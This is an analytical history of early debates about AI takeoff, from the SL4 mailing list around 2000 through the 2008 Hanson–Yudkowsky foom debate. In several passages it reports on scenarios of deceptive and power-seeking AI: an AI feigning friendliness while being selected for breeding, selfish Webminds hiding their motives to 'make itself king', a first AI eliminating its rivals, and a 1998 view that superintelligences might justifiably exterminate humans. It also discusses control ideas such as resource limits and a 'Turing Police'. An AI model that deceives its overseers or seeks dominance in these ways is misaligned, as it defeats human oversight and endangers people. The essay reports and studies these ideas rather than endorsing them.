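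The first email on SL4 went out on 6 February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, five months before the Singularity Institute was created. The name is short for Shock Level 4, where Yudkowsky had placed the Singularity in his ranking of future technologies by how shocking people find them. Foresight Institute's *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* explains that your level is the one you can face with "calm acceptance", while lower levels seem boring and higher ones look flaky. A participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians list that let people talk coherently about the most shocking ideas.

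Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said advanced topics usually took priority there over repeating the basics. Whether a seed AI would take off at all was presumably one of the basics. Sceptics had more room to argue the point on the Extropians list, so if SL4's members seldom challenged the takeoff, that is only weak evidence that anyone had answered the objections.

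The members were still a mixed group. In March 2000 one early poster, the chief executive of a small software company, recommended a telephone assistant that he rated as highly as a high-school intern doing secretarial work. Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI system for the internet, also posted there, and his view of how such systems would develop was quite different from Yudkowsky's.

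### The takeoff case restated

Yudkowsky's summary for the Extropians list in November 1999 described the same basic mechanism as in 1998. He still thought the end might come extremely fast, and in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) he allowed that it might be "over in milliseconds".

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how much work would come before a takeoff. In 1998 he had told Hanson that the history of AI was a few big wins among useless failures. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original coding and design, and that a few simple principles would not be enough, even with a lot of hardware or knowledge. The two statements are compatible, since a large design can contain a few large ideas, but the second is much closer to Hanson's view of AI research.

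The plan also started with commercial products. The first would be programming tools, such as an intelligent debugger that gave human programmers the "codic cortex" they lack. An industry would grow around these tools, and only later would somebody run the final program on rented supercomputers. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he pictured a personal AI on every personal computer a few years before the end. In his account, people would use AI for years before a takeoff, so critics who expected gradual commercial progress disagreed with him only about what would follow it.

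When the Singularity Institute replaced the industry with a private research team, it lost some of the outside scrutiny that the plan would have brought. Adrian Tymes objected on practical grounds, in a message that another member quoted on the Extropians list in April 2001. Tymes, who had built complex systems, said that you can't really build one yourself until you have published notes detailed enough for a stranger to build it. This is too strong, since companies often build complicated products in secret. It is better advice for an untested design, because writing for a stranger exposes the steps that the designer has skipped.

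The clearest statement of the takeoff case from these years is *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to SL4 on 5 August 2001. It listed the steps towards the AI he had described in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. First the parts would have to work separately, then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought that the programmers had worked out in advance. Next, the programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a simple world where the idea was obvious and useful, to see whether it would form the symbol again itself. Yudkowsky guessed that they could teach the AI tic-tac-toe at about that point, or a little earlier. He expected the general idea of "number" to be extremely difficult.

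These steps belonged to the first of three stages, in which the AI would also modify itself without understanding what it was doing. In the second, it would use its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people would mostly teach it rather than program it, until its skills, especially in design, reached the human level or it acquired more computing power. He thought the third stage would probably be the quickest.

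Yudkowsky also defined the disputed term "hard takeoff" to mean that an AI had begun a course of self-improvement that needed no significant further human help and would not stop until the AI was well above human intelligence. The term usually refers to speed, but his definition has no time limit and depends instead on whether the AI still needs human help. An AI that improved by itself for thirty years before surpassing humans would qualify, but one that surpassed them in a week with constant help from its programmers would not. Someone could therefore accept a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense and still agree with Hanson about the pace.

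Yudkowsky gave three answers to the question of when it would start:

- A conservative planner should assume that human-style intelligence would come only in the third stage, after a great deal of work.
- Anyone concerned with safety should assume that a takeoff could begin in the first or second stage.
- His own guess was that it would begin after the AI had a human style of intelligence but well before it equalled a human.

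The guess is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 forecast. Separating forecasts from precautions was a real improvement, and he gave a good reason for it. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but did not know whether they were necessary. An AI has advantages that people lack, so it might take off without some ability that people need. The work on Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay good for people as it changes itself, therefore had to be finished before a takeoff began. At the very least, the AI needed a goal of keeping its own ascent under control. Yudkowsky had set out the technical side of this in *Creating Friendly AI*.

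This is a sound argument for preparing early, but it isn't evidence that a takeoff will happen, because it rests on what nobody knows. A sceptic could accept all of it and want the precautions while still thinking a takeoff very unlikely.

### Breeding a mind instead of designing one

Leitl's main objection was to the idea that people could write such a program. On 6 September 2000 he posted a mock command telling a standard software-building tool to make an "SI", a superintelligence, followed by an error message that there was no rule for making one. He added that software had not been improving along a smooth exponential curve, and neither had some aspects of hardware, such as memory access speed. The only route he could see was to borrow from biology, either by reproducing the brain's development in a computer or by evolving programs.

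In 1998 Chislenko had put his hopes in automatic evolution, but worried that it would be too slow or too dangerous. Leitl added that it might be the only way to get a runaway. This is a problem for the seed AI, which is supposed to understand its own design. Nobody designs an evolved program, so it might understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. More's comparison with cognitive scientists would then apply to it better than to a program written by people. An evolved program could still experiment on copies of itself, but more or less blindly.

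Leitl was largely right that people would not write such a program by hand. However, neural networks are usually trained by calculating which small change to each connection would reduce the error, then making all these changes together. This is far more efficient than evolution, which keeps the best of many random variants. The difficulty of self-understanding has mattered less than one might expect. AI models now speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments, much as human researchers do, without coming close to fully understanding their own networks.

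On 25 September Leitl remarked that Yudkowsky was avoiding evolutionary algorithms, probably because he rightly suspected that the result would be extremely unlikely to be friendly to people. J. R. Molloy, who was arguing with Leitl, thought that evolution could also solve this problem, because the AIs would differ from one another and people could pick the friendliest as parents of the next generation. Leitl, exasperated, answered that the first AI to enter the loop of self-enhancement would eliminate the others, so coming a close second would be worth nothing. The variety that Molloy wanted to select from would appear only afterwards, when the winner split into many kinds.

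Molloy's remedy is ordinary animal breeding, which requires many generations under the breeder's control. This might work if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, although an AI could learn to appear friendly while people were choosing. But the breeder can't choose again after a generation that is vastly more capable. Leitl's answer is therefore valid if the takeoff is hard, but he took that for granted.

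Yudkowsky was surprised to hear this from Leitl, who he recalled had poured out "buckets of objections" when Yudkowsky was defending self-enhancement alone against "the legions of Hansonians". Leitl answered on 2 October that he could not remember objecting to that particular point, and that if he ever had, he had obviously been mistaken. He now compared self-enhancement to the origin of life, when a set of chemicals that helped to make one another must have burned "like wildfire" through the early oceans, though he added that he wouldn't bet his life on it.

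Yudkowsky had gained an ally on the takeoff, but the analogy supports it only weakly. Nobody knows how long the first self-copying chemicals took to spread. Spreading also only made them more numerous, and evolution took billions more years to produce a brain. If self-enhancing AI followed the same pattern, machines would soon be numerous, as in Hanson's growth model, but they might become more intelligent only slowly.

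Yudkowsky and Leitl still disagreed about what would happen after the first AI had won. Yudkowsky thought of the AI as an agent with purposes, and asked what goal would give it a reason to split into many kinds. Leitl thought of it as a living thing subject to selection. Hanson had taken a similar view in 1998, when he said that AIs would evolve too.

### Could people hold it back?

When Molloy asked Leitl how he would keep AIs friendly, Leitl said he knew of no way. He suggested that nobody build AIs with evolutionary algorithms until uploading was mature and as many people as possible had moved into faster and more capable forms. He did not believe that simply giving up a technology could work for long. He also rejected Molloy's idea that people with computer implants could watch for runaway programs. Leitl wrote that the biological parts would slow such people down and that useful implants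 might take too long to develop.

On 2 October, James Rogers proposed a simpler way to control an AI's growth. If the safeguards were not ready in time, its makers could put hard limits on its resources. He had heard no convincing argument that controlled growth was impossible, since an AI has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. He thought a limited AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and could help pay for moving people off the Earth before anyone ran an unlimited version. He also complained that most plans for AI were careless about deployment, as though someone would just flip a switch and change the universe. He wanted it run like a military operation, with a vast number of contingency plans.

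Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, replied the same day. He said there would be no "Turing Police" (a fictional force that hunts down illegal AIs) to track every hacker and scientist over the next twenty years. He thought the plan to leave the Earth was completely unrealistic within that time, and he denied that the institute's own plans were careless.

Atkins did not answer the technical claim, but Yudkowsky had in effect answered it in 1998, when he argued that an inefficient first AI could improve a great deal on its existing hardware. A hardware limit is therefore safe only if somebody knows how much the software could improve. The limit would still slow the AI down and prevent the later stage in which the AI gets more computers for itself.

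Atkins was right that one project's restraint doesn't bind the others, but his own institute had the same problem. A carefully built Friendly AI wouldn't stop a careless hacker either, unless it arrived first and quickly became powerful enough to do so. The institute's plan therefore depended on a fast takeoff much more than Rogers's did. In a slow takeoff, both plans would have needed some way to control everyone else's AI.

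Rogers's proposal looks more practical now than it did in 2000. Atkins imagined hackers everywhere building their own AIs, but training a leading model requires an enormous number of chips, which come from a few factories. A government could watch those factories and the largest data centres, though it would have more trouble with finished models that anyone can download.

Leitl thought perhaps there should be a Turing Police. He said the logic of the debate had led him to a position he would once never have dreamed of holding. He had no plans to campaign for it, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades. His estimate was good, since AI began to speed up AI research noticeably about twenty-five years later. He also asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would end up with what they were trying to build, especially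 if they used evolution. Atkins said they had no plans to use it. But Yudkowsky's first stage involved self-modification without understanding, so Leitl's question applied to that too.

Goertzel was calmer. On 1 October 2000 someone on SL4 asked him whether he was concerned about runaway AI, and he replied that he worried more about evil people using AI than about AI turning evil by itself. Atkins forwarded the reply to Leitl, predicting that it would give him severe indigestion. The reply included an extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book, which described a community of AIs on the internet, called Webminds after his company's system. They would trade answers and resources, and reproduce. In "a decade or so" they might be able to rewrite their own code.

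In Goertzel's view, a redesigned mind would still need time to learn from experience. Two Webminds might create a "baby" with a partly empty brain because it could become much smarter than they were, but it would need a teacher first. If every new design has to go through a childhood, each round of self-improvement takes at least as long as that childhood, however clever the designers are. This limit is less severe than it is for people, since a machine can learn faster than a child and its makers can copy it once it has learned.

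Goertzel did not expect the community to be harmless. He and his colleagues had designed Webminds that became happier when the others were happy, and their simulations suggested that this would make the group more intelligent. But one selfish Webmind among compassionate ones could "make itself king". No central authority could keep selfish Webminds out, because nobody owned the internet. He saw only one remedy, which was for the others to refuse to deal with them. Selfish Webminds would then learn to hide their selfishness, and the others would shun some innocent ones by mistake. He doubted that greater intelligence would help, since it makes agents better at both detecting deceit and deceiving.

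Goertzel's remedy, ostracism, works only against a Webmind that needs the others. A Webmind slightly ahead would lose a lot if its partners stopped trading with it, but one vastly ahead might need nothing from them. The remedy therefore assumes that no Webmind gets far ahead, and he gave no argument for that in the extract. His timetable was also about fifteen years too short.

### How hard does it get?

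Some members of the Extropians list still used Hanson's economic approach. On 29 September 2000, one member brought up the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress by 2099, measured at the year 2000's rate. Another member's reply made this sound much less dramatic. According to Hanson's growth paper, the economy was approaching a doubling time of 15 years. If progress keeps pace with output, that alone would give 2,100 years of progress in a century. For 20,000, growth would have to rise only to about 7 percent a year, which doubles output every nine and a half years.

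China's economy grew faster than that for decades without anything like a Singularity. Half of the 20,000 years would come in the last nine and a half, so most people alive during the century would see nothing as strange as the total suggests. The calculation shows that a huge total for a century is compatible with a very soft takeoff. Kurzweil could still be right about progress, since technology might advance much faster than output.

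During the symposium, Mitchell Porter had suggested modelling how hard it is to increase intelligence. In *Six theses on superintelligence*, posted to the Extropians list on 9 February, Porter (2001) proposed a general theory of self-enhancement as a problem in theoretical computer science. He thought there was probably a best strategy for increasing intelligence, which no other strategy could beat except by luck or within one particular field. He also thought this strategy was in some way equivalent to calculating better and better approximations of Chaitin's halting probability, or Omega.

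Omega is the chance that a computer which reads a random program, bit by bit, will eventually stop. A computer can approach this value from below by running all possible programs side by side and adding 1/2ⁿ to a total whenever a program of n bits stops. A three-bit program that stops, for example, adds an eighth.

Anders Sandberg asked what this had to do with intelligence. Porter replied that anyone who knows the first N bits of Omega can find out whether any N-bit program will stop. They run programs until the total reaches those N bits. Any N-bit program still running then will never stop, because stopping would push the total above Omega. Many mathematical problems can be settled by knowing whether a certain program stops. For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. In Porter's sketch, a superintelligence would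 have a core that spent its time approximating Omega and other modules that used the results.

If Porter was right, the improvements get harder extremely quickly. The total cannot reach the first N bits until the longest-running N-bit program that ever stops has stopped. Mathematicians have proved that this time eventually outgrows any function a computer can calculate, including repeated doubling. A mind whose hardware became a billion times faster would eventually gain almost nothing by this measure. Hanson had argued only that difficulty might keep pace with ability, but Porter's argument implies that difficulty would grow far faster.

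But Omega is a poor measure of what an AI needs for a takeoff. A program that learns to write faster code or design better chips becomes more capable without gaining another bit of Omega. Porter saw this problem and wanted to use his theory to identify the environments in which a mind would always need modules for particular fields that did more than consult the core. He suspected that most environments might be like this. Sandberg called it a very interesting question and said he would have to think hard about it. If Porter's suspicion was correct, the speed of a takeoff would depend mainly on how quickly those modules improved, which his theory didn't address.

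The same mathematics limits how well a program can understand its own code. No general method can tell, for every possible rewrite, whether the new version will ever finish running. But an AI doesn't need such a method to improve itself. Like human programmers, it could restrict itself to changes it can check, or test the others and stop any that run too long.

### An AI that would rather not

Porter's fifth thesis was that a mind could reach superintelligence from almost any set of goals, as long as pursuing them did not hinder its self-enhancement. Nick Bostrom later popularized a similar idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross was not sure he agreed with Porter. He said that humans are the only example we have, and that they are only marginally intelligent.

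In *how shall the singularity take off?*, posted to the Extropians list in December 2001, spike took up the case Porter had made an exception for and asked whether there could be machine Luddites. Some people openly want to reverse the growth of knowledge and destroy what a successful group has created, and spike asked how anyone could be certain that an AI of human ability or above would not get the same idea. Such an AI might also be much better than people at slowing the Singularity down. The result could be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real Spike (Damien Broderick's name for the Singularity).

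Both kinds of takeoff were familiar subjects by then. spike later recalled discussing them with a group at Extro 5, the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference. In the hardest version he knew of, the AI would write all the necessary software in the last few minutes, without human guidance.

The argument that an AI might be reluctant to improve itself was new. More and Hanson had doubted that an AI could improve itself quickly, but they had not asked whether it would choose to. An AI that cares about something, and cannot be sure that a smarter successor will care about it too, has the same reason to be careful that people have. A cautious AI might spend years on that problem before making any large change to itself.

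One reluctant AI would not be enough to prevent a takeoff, because somebody could build a less reluctant one, or its makers might train the reluctance out of it. The delay would last only if reluctant AIs were common, or if one of them were powerful enough to stop the rest. An AI that powerful would already be well ahead of everyone else.

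## How much of the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate had already been argued in 1998?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the argument again in 2008, ten years after the symposium, and most of what they said about self-improvement had a precedent in September 1998. By then they shared a blog called Overcoming Bias. Hanson was an economics professor at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked for the institute he had helped create in 2000. They disagreed about whether an AI could "foom", or improve its own abilities so quickly that a small project's machine would soon dominate the world.

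*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects more than fifty posts, including three by guests Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other in long posts and then continued in the comments. The book is over 700 pages long because it also contains a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

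The debate began in June 2008, when Hanson argued on the blog that economic growth might be due to speed up again, with the economy then doubling every week to every month. On 23 June, Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was "drawing the wrong graph". He thought it made no sense to predict the same growth rate whatever the next big invention was. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the invention was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he would not accept a one-month limit on the doubling time if it was an AI that rewrote its own code.

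Hanson and Yudkowsky talked about it again at a conference in Oxford, and Hanson reopened the argument publicly on 12 November. Six days later he wrote that they agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

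Hanson and Yudkowsky did not exchange probability estimates in 1998. The estimates they gave in 2008 make the dispute look smaller than its tone suggests, since someone who put the chance of a hard takeoff at only 1 percent might still want people to prepare for it.

| Subject | 1998 | 2008 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the past | Yudkowsky: "not a time for analogic reasoning" | Yudkowsky: AI is "a new thing under the Sun" | Sharpened |
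| Self-improvement | Yudkowsky: "C" optimized by "C" | Yudkowsky: no "protected meta level" | Sharpened |
| Shape of the rise | Yudkowsky: a climber goes "from bottom to top" or gets stuck | Yudkowsky: the curve is "either flat" or "FOOM" | Repeated, with new evidence |
| Lenat and Cyc | Hanson: progress needs "small knowledge chunks" | Hanson defends Cyc again | Repeated |
| An AI working alone | Hanson doubts an "isolated" seed AI | Hanson: tools need "thousands of small insights" | Sharpened |
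| Nanotechnology | Yudkowsky: "I take Drexler's word" | Yudkowsky: an AI "armed with molecular nanotechnology" | Repeated for AI, sharpened as a separate case |

### Analogies and the outside view

In 1998 Yudkowsky rejected every comparison on Hanson's list, including those that favoured his own side. By 2008 he could explain when he thought comparisons worked. Engineers understand each part of a moon rocket precisely enough to calculate its path before anyone has launched one. People planning a building project do better with what he called the Outside View, which means looking up how long similar projects took and ignoring their reasons for thinking this one will go faster. But if something is truly new, they only end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. For those cases he would use a "Weak Inside View", which meant picturing the causes at work and drawing only rough conclusions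 that had very strong support.

His example was Moore's law, which he had dismissed as a worthless argument in a post of 24 September 1998. Computers had improved at a steady pace for decades, but human engineers had designed them all, and human neurons had run at the same speed throughout. He said he would be "downright indignant" if progress did not speed up when minds a million times faster replaced the engineers, but he declined to say how much faster it would be.

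This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it is consistent with an economy that grew ten times as fast, and with Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling. In 2008, as in 1998, Yudkowsky needed an argument about the size of the increase.

Hanson objected to the word "analogy" and preferred "abstraction", meaning a description that keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest. In his example, the length of a hammer and the weight of its head determine how hard it hits, while its length and conductivity explain why nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm. He likewise used the parts of growth economics that seemed relevant to AI. Thousands of researchers had tested those ideas over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his own.

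Yudkowsky found a flaw in Hanson's hammer example. Hanson had written that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still very awkward to carry. People notice this because they picture themselves packing the pin, so the causal picture comes before the abstraction. Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson nearly assumed his conclusion by grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together as "singularities".

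That is a fair criticism, since Hanson said he had grouped those events by their sudden speed-ups in growth, without an agreed theory of what caused them. But it does not make Yudkowsky's private causal picture reliable, because he could leave something out as easily as Hanson left out the pin, and fewer people had checked his picture. Hanson also relied on his trend less than his critics might suppose, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth periods would not continue roughly as before.

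### Folding the graph

In 1998 Yudkowsky distinguished an AI that optimises itself from humans, whom evolution optimises. Hanson answered that cultures change themselves too, and Yudkowsky addressed this in a later version of his argument. Cats do not redesign the natural selection that produces them. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains stay much the same. He called the part that stays unchanged the "protected meta level". A few inventions had reached it, such as sex, which changed how evolution works, and to a lesser extent writing and science, which changed how people think. An AI that understood all its own code would have no protected level.

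He argued that writing and science are powerful but have only a shallow effect on the brain. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing, because the advice only works on a mind that evolution has already made able to follow it. This argument is better than the 1998 version because it accepts that a culture improves itself and identifies what the culture cannot change.

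He described the result as folding a graph in on itself. Suppose the quality of a design depends on the total work that has gone into it. A designer of fixed ability supplies work at a constant rate, while a machine that redesigns itself supplies work at a rate that rises with its own quality. The outcomes are then as follows:

- If quality rises with the square root of the work, the fixed designer makes slower and slower progress, and the self-improving machine makes steady progress.
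- If quality rises in proportion to the work, the fixed designer makes steady progress and the machine grows exponentially.
- If quality rises exponentially with the work, the fixed designer produces exponential growth and the machine reaches infinity in a finite time.

So folding makes every curve steeper but does not remove the intermediate cases. Yudkowsky's illustration was a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has travelled, which gives ordinary exponential growth. In the same comment, which he said he had written in a rush, he claimed, as he had with his ladder in September 1998, that an AI's curve would be flat below some threshold and a foom above it.

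In 1998 Yudkowsky said that any reasonable function gives either a flat or a sharp curve, which is false. He softened the claim in his 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", where he said only that the functions in between were unlikely. He argued that a soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared it to flying through an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

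When Hanson asked in 1998 why an AI's rate of improvement should be a strongly convex function of its intelligence, Yudkowsky replied that each big jump would let the AI redesign itself, until it became superintelligent or got stuck. In 2008 he also offered evidence, pointing out that optimisers on Earth had worked at a fairly constant rate while their products improved at an accelerating one. If those improvements also sped up the optimiser, he argued, growth would usually be faster than exponential. To the objection that each step might take exponentially more work, he replied that natural selection had acted on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and that the later gains in intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially longer.

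This was an advance because it connected the shape of the curve to something that had happened. But the optimisers were not constant. By Yudkowsky's own account, farming left a hundred times as many human brains in the world, and more inventors would speed up invention even if each new idea were as hard to find as the last. There was also no scale on which the steps from ape to human were equal. One reader, Phil Goetz, added that conditions might have favoured intelligence only for a while. Our ancestors' quick progress would then be partly luck, and any species able to ask the question would have had similar luck.

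Goetz also objected that repeated research on a single subject brings only logarithmic returns, and gave the rising cost of keeping up with Moore's law as an example. Hanson had made the same kind of objection in 1998. Yudkowsky replied that the historical evidence nearly ruled out such a law of diminishing returns for intelligence, and asked what else could slow progress. He thought that bureaucracy slowed human economies, and that an AI could remove any such mechanism from itself. An AI might be able to remove bureaucracy, but that would not help with a shortage of good ideas, which was what Goetz had in mind.

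Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, asked how an AI would recognise an improvement. If it wrote a new program for storing memories, the program might store them better but retrieve them worse. He also wondered whether each improvement would help with the next, or whether the AI would stall like the optimizing compiler that Yudkowsky had used as an example in 1998. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what each of its parts was for and how much that was worth, so it could weigh storage against retrieval. If the AI lacked that insight, he said, human programmers would probably drive most of its improvement.

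That concession matters for speed because the AI improves at about the programmers' pace as long as they do most of the work. The fast stage begins only when the AI understands its own parts well enough to judge changes to them. In 1998 Yudkowsky had called this ability the understanding of architecture, and had guessed that it was the decisive one.

Yudkowsky had also changed the quantities in his argument. In 1998 he wrote of power, optimisation and intelligence. In 2008 he explained the speed of progress by the resources available, how efficiently a process uses them, and the "optimization slope", meaning how many good improvements lie close to the present design and how large they are. He asked whether these improvements were "low-hanging or high-hanging" fruit. Hanson had already argued that easy improvements run out, and Yudkowsky now included this as a variable, though he still had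 no measurement of it for an AI.

### Testing the theory on history

In September 1998 Hanson had asked Yudkowsky what empirical evidence could support his theory if no analogies were relevant. Hanson now tried to provide a test himself. If changes to the designer matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with the arrival of cells, sex, writing and science.

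He compared this with the fossil record, in which one source placed the most dramatic events at 3.8, 3.5, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 billion years ago. At most two of the five, the first cells and the first sexual organisms with complex cells, matched Yudkowsky's second group, and none matched the first. The record of human growth was also a poor match. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson also doubted that scientific thinking caused the industrial revolution, since such thinking had appeared in many times and places without that effect. He thought networks of specialists were a more likely cause.

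Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky was interested in how fast designs improve, which population and output reflect only indirectly. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food may replace the old kind, yet the same supply of rabbits will support about 9 percent fewer wolves. Better weapons could similarly reduce the human population.

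The wolf is a good example, and it weakens Hanson's test. It also leaves Yudkowsky's theory very hard to test, because he proposed no other record of how fast designs had improved. He suggested looking at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but he had no figures. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had some data to connect his ideas to, since otherwise he could not see where Yudkowsky's confidence came from. Yudkowsky said he needed a much looser fit, because he was only asking whether the curves fell into the narrow range that would allow a soft takeoff. But he could not say that a curve missed that range without knowing roughly where the curve was.

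### One project or a whole industry

Hanson and Yudkowsky repeated their 1998 argument about Lenat almost unchanged in 2008. In 1998 Hanson had urged Yudkowsky to take Lenat's own conclusions from EURISKO seriously. In 2008 Yudkowsky again praised EURISKO and thought Lenat had wasted his later career on Cyc. Hanson replied with a post called "I Heart Cyc", again defending Lenat's view that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Neither had much new evidence, since Cyc had not yet begun to learn on its own and Lenat had not given up.

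Hanson's argument about isolation became much more precise. In 1998 he asked Yudkowsky why an AI working alone should find a long stream of easy improvements when human progress was social. In 2008 he listed conditions that determine whether one competitor gets far ahead of the rest. A lead grows if past winners find it easier to win again, or if product quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors use common standards, or if firms buy parts from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. He thought the first living things had eliminated all their rivals, while farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

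Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. One was how differently the competitors' designs work, which affects whether they can use each other's discoveries. Another was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He said he focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why an AI should have more cumulative advantage than a team of people improving their tools.

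In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that a new technology starts with many incompatible designs and then settles on a few. As AI matured, projects could therefore share improvements more easily, and none could get far ahead by keeping its own to itself. Unlike the 1998 argument, this one predicted a trend that people could watch for. Google's competitors adopted the Transformer, as Hanson would have expected. Their doing so is weaker evidence about a time when AIs make most of the discoveries and a company can keep them inside its own systems.

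In 2008 Yudkowsky still forecast an AI that would think millions of times faster than people and invent molecular factories that can copy themselves. But in "Total Nano Domination" he also considered nanotechnology without a self-improving AI, and asked why a computer company cannot take over the world while the owner of the first such factories perhaps could. A computer company depends on the rest of the economy for its machines and materials, but the owner of factories that can copy themselves might not.

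Hanson answered with parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argues that futurists regularly exaggerate how self-sufficient a new technology will be, whether it is a space colony, a nanotechnology factory or an AI. So part of the 2008 debate on this point had been written nine years earlier. The essay is a good warning about a common mistake, but we can't infer from futurists' habits how many outside supplies a particular machine would need.

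### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson's best new thought experiment was an imaginary company called UberTool. Sometimes the tools in a set help improve one another, so the whole set improves together. Such bursts usually end quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate. UberTool plans to create such a burst in private. It will sell a few minor patents, use its best inventions only to make better inventions, and emerge when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance.

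Yudkowsky said that the invention would have to be as impressive as brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set the standard too low. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because its founders would not be acting as if they believed in their plan.

Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He led a skilled group for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing. He had seen sooner than almost anyone what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, could do. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson noted that Engelbart had never claimed he would take over the world, but that his tools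 do not seem to have made his team radically productive even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He later replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that a mouse helps a programmer edit text but doesn't make the programmer much better at inventing the next mouse, and doesn't change the programmer's brain.

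I think Yudkowsky was right that Engelbart's failure is little evidence about a machine that can redesign its own mind. But it does count against the weaker but common claim that we should expect any loop in which tools improve tools to run away. It also shows how much a promising loop can depend on outside funding. A modern AI company that uses its models to build the next ones is much closer to UberTool than Engelbart was, except that it sells its models and has many investors who expect a return.

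### Emulations, locality and goals

In 1998 Hanson had put off replying to Bostrom's argument about uploads. In 2008 he made uploads, which he now called brain emulations, his main scenario. He had already published an article about them, "If Uploads Come First", in 1994. He agreed with most older AI researchers that success with hand-coded AI was many decades away. Trends suggested that emulations would take two to six decades, so he guessed they would arrive first.

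Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" described a very fast change in which companies would make a great many copies of a skilled worker once copying cost less than the worker's wages, and wages would fall as the economy surged. But rival firms, suppliers and investors would all share in the surge, and Hanson saw no reason why one project should end up owning everything. Shulman answered that the first project with a working emulation could copy its own best researchers and set them to improve the emulations. Bostrom had made the same argument on 8 September 1998, except that his version included a molecular laboratory. Both versions depend on whether fast minds soon run out of things they can do without new hardware or experiments.

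Engineers built the AI of the 2020s by training neural networks, rather than by writing its abilities by hand, as Yudkowsky favoured, or copying them from a brain, as Hanson favoured. This affects Hanson's argument more, because he expected emulations to come first partly on the evidence of slow progress in hand-coding.

In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how fast change would be. By 2008 Hanson's emulation scenario included a period in which the economy might double every week, so speed was no longer their main disagreement. Hanson denied that the takeoff would be local, meaning confined to one machine or team while everyone else fell behind. Sandberg and Bostrom had discussed locality in 1998, but it had been a side issue between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Making it central was an improvement, because a fast change that everyone takes part in calls for very different preparations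 from one that a single project controls.

Yudkowsky changed his mind most about what an AI would do once it had won. In his comment for the 1998 symposium, he warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He expected superintelligences to be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated us, he wrote, they would have reasons that we would accept if we were as intelligent. He thought it was dangerous to give an AI any fixed goal. An order to serve humans, for example, would fail if the AI came to apply the word "humans" to robots. So he had already noticed that a goal can go wrong, and he had concluded that programmers should let the AI discover its own.

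By 2008 Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite. He used "Friendly" to describe what an AI ultimately values and how it finally behaves, and thought the programmers had to get this right. He had changed his mind after the symposium but several years before 2008, since *Creating Friendly AI* dates from the SL4 period, so his readers already knew this view.

Hanson and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other over the word "friendliness", which Hanson had used as a heading for the question of whether one competitor would dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than every rival could still be friendly if it neither killed people nor told them what to do. Hanson thought the danger was lower when no competitor got far ahead, so he wanted people to encourage shared standards and leaks. Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on the winner's values, and that sharing would not save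 anybody if several AIs with bad values finished close together.

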